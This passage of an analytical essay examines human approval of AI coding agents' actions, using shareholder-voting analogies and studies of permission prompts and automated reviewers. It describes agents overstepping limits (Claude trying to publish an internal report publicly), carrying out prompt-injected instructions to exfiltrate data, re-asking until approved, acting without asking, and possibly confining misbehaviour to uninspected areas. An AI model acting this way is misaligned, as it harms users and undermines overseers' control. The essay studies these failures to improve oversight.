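Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests without reading them. It also accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. As with shareholder votes, the approval rate alone can't show whether users would refuse a bad request.

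### A dangerous command in a routine session

To measure the detection rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command existed only in that text, so approving it did nothing.

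Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks an agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

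Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people may have been less useful where the reviewer failed. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because it rests on six refusals.

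Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in the session, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's detection rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

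Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

That second possibility is the main reason to be cautious about the 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command deleted everything. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is often sensible. Developers might refuse more often on a computer that held their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

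The experiment also included only one dangerous command per session, so it shows what share of testers missed that command but not whether those testers would miss another. Someone who had approved a disastrous command and seen the result might read much more carefully afterwards.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, either. A reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, so the comparison needs this rate as well as the detection rate.

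Anthropic was also promoting its own product. In the article that presented the results, it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default and reported that customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code changes. The dangerous commands in the test may well have resembled those the company had designed the reviewer to block. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the reviewer would probably still do better on obvious dangers in a fairer test, but independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment to find out how much better.

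### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because the agent might otherwise persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. A person answering a permission prompt may have just read those explanations.

A quick check looks for possible danger before each action goes ahead. If it finds any, the model reasons through the case more carefully. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

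The complete system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them, so attentive people sometimes catch what the reviewer would miss.

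According to the earlier article, the reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, Anthropic still advised users to personally check high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

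This comparison involves real work, but users chose how to run their sessions, so the two groups may have been doing different things. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged milder problems in sessions with the automated reviewer, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would contain serious harm even if the reviewer prevented no harm.

On 14 August, the reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, and in October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

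*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Automated review reduces the burden on users but can make decisions harder for them to see.

### Why users refuse more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. So people who approve nearly every command are still willing to say no to the same agent.

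Plans may get more attention because there are fewer of them. A user might read one plan at the start of a task and then face dozens of prompts while the agent carries it out. But testers refused only 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early on, before they had much chance to tire, so the smaller number of plans probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Plans are also easier to understand than commands. Users can compare a plan with what they asked for, but to judge a command, they may need to know what an unfamiliar tool does and which files it will affect.

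Users may also refuse more plans because more plans are wrong. A safe plan can still differ from what the user wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while agents were working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The second, at 54%, was that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users could often spot the two most common problems in a plan.

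Rejecting a plan can be part of working out what to do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents partly by planning with them. Large investors similarly discuss a share plan with the board and get it changed before the vote. If many rejected plans are drafts that the user wants to improve, the 39% is weak evidence of whether users would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise attractive plan.

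Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. If users caught it more often in the plan, the higher refusal rate for plans would not be due only to their being wrong more often.

### Requests in plain language

People without technical knowledge can be fairly good at refusing requests they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions; 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

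One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, which the prompts described in plain language. They refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, but only about 6% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

Their answers depended heavily on the proposed action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Twelve let it read private messages, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

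This detection rate is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the two tests differed in several ways. Yan's participants should have refused seven of 18 requests, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would allow an assistant to do, so permissions were already on their minds. And an action beyond the task isn't necessarily harmful. For example, when the assistant offered to add $12 of travel insurance to a booking, some people may have approved because they liked the idea.

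Another group of 35 people could set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The options were "always allow", "always block" and "ask", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They approved 67% of the assistant's requests to take actions beyond the tasks, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

Part of this difference arose because people who had blocked a kind of action never saw prompts about it, so those prompts went to more permissive people. But even counting the automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already protected themselves.

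Yan's participants supervised a simulation in which none of the money or messages were real. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that people approve whatever a computer asks them to.

### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some respondents gave more than one answer.

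Many people try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Similarly, some funds vote manually at contentious meetings and use software to vote at the rest. This approach works only if people notice the risk before they click, and most of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't.

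A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

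Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A system that learned from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions the user never really considered.

These answers describe what people think they do. The respondents volunteered after hearing about the survey from professional contacts or on social media. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, most respondents might well have approved Anthropic's planted command too.

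The survey by Wu and colleagues, run in August and September 2026, found less careful habits. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. About a fifth often did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, and over a third for requests to use the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote were not clearly more careful about permission prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. It seems that people can examine an agent's work closely and still approve its requests without close review, much as Claude Code's users reject plans and approve commands.

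Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, either of which might lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests.

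Wu and colleagues found that developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving more often without close review for six of the seven action types. Fund families, by contrast, did more research on companies where they had more money at stake. Developers on critical systems may rely on tests and colleagues to catch mistakes later, but those checks can't undo a deletion or a password leak.

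### When reading the prompt wouldn't help

Some bad approvals have causes other than inattention. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, the agent had done harm. The others described weaknesses or ways to exploit them.

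The researchers classified 100 of the reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work. They judged that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 cases, or 36%. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't given users enough information to judge the action. A few cases involved both.

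A prompt to run a program called setup.py illustrates the second problem. The prompt looks routine but doesn't show all the instructions the program contains, so a user could read it carefully and still approve something harmful. A shareholder has the same difficulty if the proxy statement leaves out an important fact.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the requested action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list and, an hour later, asks to send a file to an outside company. Each request could be reasonable alone, but together they could disclose the customers' details. The user would have to remember the first request to see the danger in the second.

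Users who stopped the prompts were often trying to get work done. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so it could clear out duplicate files. Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. People rarely post about a dangerous command they refused, so the collection omits most cases where a prompt worked. It does show that prompts fail in at least two ways, only one of which involves inattention.

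In the reports, the software that ran the agent and was supposed to restrain it contributed to 218 of the 290 cases, and the model's mistakes contributed to 168. The numbers overlap because a case could have several causes. Other safeguards had often already failed by the time a user approved a harmful command.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, because supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. To make AI safe, regulators and companies often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a system's decisions, for example by approving its actions.

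The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't report a new experiment. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to take over. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues say that users of an AI agent must judge whether each of its steps is safe while also trying to finish their own task. To judge this well, they must keep track of the agent's plan, the tools it uses and what it has already done, often while it produces information faster than they can read it. People under that load tend to look for shortcuts. The paper cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

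Users who take these shortcuts understand the work less, which makes the next request harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose skills as well as attention over months or years, and new developers might never acquire those skills.

The studies of permission prompts support this argument's claim about attention. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. None of the studies of permission prompts followed the same people for months to see whether they became worse at recognising dangerous actions.

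People may also supervise agents differently as they gain experience, without getting worse at it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. A developer who ignores routine prompts but stops the agent when something looks wrong may supervise it better than a beginner who clicks "yes" every few seconds.

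Interrupting works only if the user is watching and can act in time, and a single command can delete a folder before anyone reacts. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give agents longer and harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. The study counted interruptions but not the harmful actions that users failed to stop, so it can't show whether experienced users detect a larger share of harmful actions.

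## How to keep human approval of an AI agent's decisions meaningful

A user who supervises an AI agent alone always casts the deciding vote, which almost no shareholder does. But the user still has to spend time reading, may rely on an automated reviewer, and answers requests that the agent wrote.

### Attention without free riding

A user working on their own project who refuses a harmful command keeps the whole benefit, so there is nobody to free ride on. Reading a request still pays only if:

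chance the request is harmful × chance that reading reveals it × loss avoided > cost of reading

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading reveals the harm half the time, and approving a harmful request would cost the user $200. Reading a request is then worth 10 cents on average. If it takes 30 seconds and the user values their time at $60 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so clicking "yes" without reading is reasonable. But if approving a harmful request would wipe out a $20,000 project, reading would be worth $10.

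Users often can't tell which case they are in until they have read the request. It would help if software sorted requests by the possible loss before showing them.

The incentive is weaker when the loss falls on someone else. An employee who approves a command on a company database saves time, while the employer and its customers suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Like the index fund manager who keeps 1% of any gain, the employee has less reason to study the decision than the people whose property is at risk would want.

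### A reviewer from the agent's maker

An automated reviewer does for users roughly what a proxy advisor does for funds. It reviews requests that users have too little reason to study themselves, and it repeats its mistakes for everyone who relies on it.

Funds choose their own proxy advisor, but Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the reviewer that checks it. Wrongly blocked actions annoy paying customers, and customers bear most of the loss when the reviewer misses a harmful action, so any company in this position could be tempted to make its reviewer lenient. A reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's might also share the agent's blind spots.

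Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks in the first test and 7% in the second, after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement didn't come only from learning known examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in material the models read. None succeeded with the reviewer switched on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the reviewer could have added very little protection in that test.

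Neither result settles whether Anthropic's reviewer is independent. A direct test of favouritism would be to see how it judges the same commands when another company's agent proposes them, but Anthropic doesn't report one. Users could instead buy a reviewer from a different company, but they would have to give that company access to their work.

A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands, one group of 44 people had help from a model that approved some actions and referred the rest to them. The model approved eight of the 11 necessary actions and referred all seven that went beyond the tasks, but people then approved those seven 46% of the time. Similarly, most of the board proposals that ISS opposes still pass.

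### How the agent shapes its requests

Managers choose what goes on the ballot. An agent likewise words its own requests, decides how to divide the work among them, and asks whenever it reaches a step that needs approval. It can also ask again much more easily than a board, which may have to wait a year after losing a vote. If a user refuses a bad request 80% of the time, and each answer is independent, an agent that asks three times has a 49% chance of being approved at least once.

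Dividing a task into steps can hide a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

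A board has a motive for winning its votes, but an agent may come to write requests that are easy to approve even without such a motive. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can use approvals as a signal of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could make those summaries more common, even if nobody intended it. They argue for this possibility from related research and don't demonstrate it experimentally.

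Users have one advantage over shareholders. Software can write the approval request from a record of what the agent is about to do, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description. The software can also cancel the approval if the agent changes the file or the recipient afterwards.

### Whether refusal deters an agent

A chief executive might drop a bad deal because a public defeat would damage her career. An AI agent loses only a few seconds when a user says no, so even a high chance of refusal gives it little reason to hold back a request that might succeed.

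*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes this point more broadly. Economists and lawyers have long studied how to control people who act on someone else's behalf, and their usual tools are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these tools might not work for AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

An agent that expects refusal could still change what it proposes if its training penalised it for refused requests. For that to work, the people giving feedback would have to refuse bad requests. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so an agent trained on answers like theirs would learn that dangerous requests are usually approved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could limit its bad behaviour to those areas.

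Anthropic describes what happened after one refusal inside the company. An upload to an internal drive had failed, and Claude tried to publish the report it was uploading on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

That is detection followed by a correction. Deterrence would mean that Claude expected a refusal and so never proposed the public site. Researchers could test for deterrence by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without review, telling it which applied, and counting its dangerous proposals. They would also have to count what the agent did without asking, because one developer's refusals led Codex to stop asking but keep working.

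### A reviewer who tires

If approval has to work mainly through detection, the reviewer's attention matters a great deal. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking the reviewer about more actions could make a system less safe.

Turan deliberately chose 125 difficult actions that a coding agent might propose, and judged that 83 of them needed a person's approval or should not happen at all. Software gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically.

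The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity, C. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = 100% − 2 points × (number of requests − C)

With C = 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per request, to 70% at request 40 and 20% at request 65, where it stays.

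| Reviewer's capacity, C | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, escalating 64% of the actions produces 80 requests, the last 15 of which come after the reviewer has reached the minimum. Escalating everything produces 125 requests, 60 of them after that point. Turan's system is safer with fewer requests, even though the software then lets some dangerous actions through without asking anyone.

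Asking less often is safer only if most of the actions left out are harmless, so this works only because the software is fairly good at picking out safe actions. If it chose 80 of the 125 at random, the reviewer would on average catch fewer dangerous actions than by seeing them all, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, which must be far more than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The 64% is therefore not a suitable target.

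The formula also doesn't account for attention recovering. If a break reset the count, a reviewer with C = 25 could handle the 125 requests in five sessions and catch everything, so escalating every action would again be safest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. Under Turan's model, these measures could help a lot, but only because of an assumption that nobody has yet checked against real reviewers of agents' actions.

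### A short list of reserved decisions

Under company law, shareholders vote on mergers, while the board decides ordinary business. An agent could similarly run routine commands on its own and ask for approval only before a few kinds of action, such as deleting data, spending money or sending information outside the company. The drawback is that nobody would see its other actions before they happened.

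People seem to have firm views about some items on such a list. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act with full administrator rights. They agreed less about deleting files, which 23.4% would never allow.

But people may not keep to those limits when they set the rules themselves. When Yan let people set rules in advance, only 16 of their 140 rules were "never". They blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond their tasks than people who approved every action. They also blocked fewer than the group with the model reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

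The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so the people with the weakest protection didn't notice that it was weak.

It may therefore be better for an employer or software maker to fix part of the list in advance. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. Users who want to send them must switch to another mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own absolute bans. People can still get around these limits, but not by clicking "yes" without thinking.

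The best objection to a short list is that software has to recognise which actions are on it. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories from their names and descriptions. If a user had banned a category, the model would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones might cause fewer errors. But if the software puts a dangerous action in the wrong category, the action would run without a request for approval, which is worse than a request that the user skims.

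### Approving plans

A user could also approve a plan at the start and let the agent carry out the steps. Users already refuse far more plans than permission prompts, and one plan takes less time to read than dozens of commands.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Getting involved helped people fix faulty plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but it took a lot of mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and sometimes made the plan worse.

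The main objection to approving plans is that a bad plan can look sensible. A study by He and colleagues found that involving users didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled some users into trusting it when it was wrong. A user who approves such a plan may also pay less attention to the steps that follow, because the matter seems settled.

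The agent can also depart from a good plan, so users probably need some checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single confirmation at the end of a task with several during it. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which saved the most time when the agent made its mistake early. These results suggest that intermediate checks are more convenient, but they don't show that the checks help people catch more harmful actions.

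Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A user who stops an agent from deleting a folder may mean "keep this folder" or "stop trying to free up space". If the agent can't tell which, it may look for something else to delete.

### One matter per request

The SEC's rule against bundling stops a board from combining an attractive change with an unattractive one in a single vote. The same rule for agents would let the user approve a useful command without also approving a risky one. But it would also mean more requests, and more chances to hide a harmful result by spreading it across several steps that each look harmless.

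*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests reducing the second problem by showing how the pending step connects to earlier ones. In the invoice example, the request would show the user's instruction to send only totals, followed by a note that the agent had built the file from the full invoice data and was about to send it to the auditor.

The researchers tested this on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, and groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

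| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

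Showing people more information seems to have helped a lot, but it is less clear that spelling out the consequence adds much to a full log. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with uncertainty ranging from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, so they had more freedom to choose among possible comparisons.

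The best version took about 17 seconds longer per decision than a short description, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 requests. Users would probably not spend that much extra time every day for many weeks, and the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. Half of its requests were also harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

The linked version also did no better than the full log where help was most needed, when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the full log or the linked version. The warning can appear only if software has tracked the data correctly, and the researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

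### Silence as refusal

In the Warner merger, unvoted shares had the same effect as votes against. An agent could likewise treat silence as refusal and take no action on the reserved list until someone approves it. This protects a user who is away, and it removes any advantage from asking when nobody is watching.

An agent that stops at midnight to ask a trivial question may lose a night's work waiting for an answer, and its user may respond by switching the requests off. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that it had adopted the automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Stopping can also do harm, for instance if the agent was repairing a failing server.

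A stronger objection is that most dangerous requests get through because someone approves them, not because no one responds. Anthropic's testers were at their computers and clicked "approve", which treating silence as refusal would not have prevented. Yan's experiment can't show what effect the rule would have, because participants had to answer each request they received.

### A second person

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. A developer with a deadline benefits from approving it, while a colleague on another team might not.

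But the colleague costs more and knows less about the task. Free riding can also return, since each reviewer may assume that the other has read the request properly. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and make their mistakes independently. Requiring both to approve would stop about 25% of those commands. The figure would be lower if each reviewer took less care because of the other, and people might find two careless approvals more reassuring than one.

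A second human reviewer therefore makes most sense for a few actions with large consequences, such as changing a live payment system. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the roles but haven't tested the idea. Anthropic and Yan tested models as reviewers, so their experiments can't show how much a second person would add.

### Planted requests and random checks

An employer could directly measure how often reviewers catch dangerous requests by occasionally inserting a fake one, much as Anthropic did in its study. Approving the fake would do nothing except show that the reviewer had missed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

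Planted requests might also give reviewers more reason to read each request. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and one request in 50 is a test, a reviewer will see about 20 tests for each harmful real request. But the reviewer may learn to recognise tests and stay careless about everything else. A manager might also use the results to judge employees' performance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance.

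A few tests also aren't enough to judge one reviewer. Someone who catches only half of all dangerous requests has a 3% chance of catching five tests in a row. It takes dozens of tests to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one with any confidence, and each test interrupts real work. Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can measure attention, but each tester saw only one, so the study can't show whether repeated tests improve attention.

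An expert could instead closely review a small, random share of real approvals. This resembles the proposal to hold shareholder votes on randomly chosen deals and has a similar limitation, because it changes behaviour only if people care about being caught.

If people in a company approve 10,000 actions a month, including 17 harmful ones, an expert who checks a random 2% will find a harmful one about every three months. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch rare disasters, and the agent may already have deleted the data by the time the expert looks. But an employee who approves 500 actions a month can expect to explain ten of them, which may be enough to discourage blind clicking. Holding the selected actions until the expert has checked them would prevent some of the harm, but it would also cause random delays.

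Mitchell and colleagues recommend retrospective audits as one of several measures to use together, but they don't report a trial of random review. If random review works, it will be by changing how people answer approval requests, because an audit has no consequences for the agent unless its developers use the results in training.

### Who answers for an approved action

Approval can also shift responsibility. An informed shareholder vote in Delaware can protect directors from a lawsuit, and a click on "approve" could similarly make an agent's mistake look like the user's decision. Kolt asks who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm, and argues that supporting liability requires new technical and legal infrastructure. An agent can't pay damages, so the loss must fall on some mix of the user, the user's employer, and the companies that built the model and the software around it.

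Mitchell and colleagues complain that users currently bear almost all the burden of oversight, which developers and the organisations that deploy agents should share. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show that other safeguards have often failed before a user approves something harmful.

Delaware's conditions for relying on a shareholder vote suggest a fair way to divide responsibility. Shareholders must know the important facts, be free to refuse and have no separate stake in the deal. A user who approves a program called setup.py without any way to see what it will do lacks the important facts, so the company that designed the prompt should bear more of the blame. An employee who must answer hundreds of requests to meet a deadline isn't very free to refuse, so the employer who set the deadline should bear more of the blame.

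This approach would lead to arguments about what each user saw and could have understood, so companies would have to keep records of their prompts. If it went so far that users never had to answer for their approvals, they would have even less reason to read the requests. A user who ignores a plain warning that a command will delete the company's database should still bear some responsibility.

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from different organisations work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. Someone who approved one agent's reasonable request might have had no way to see what another company's agent would do with the result.

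Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed for human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override or disregard the system's output. They must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

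The Act therefore requires more than a person who clicks "approve". But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this for every decision. Many ordinary coding assistants probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.
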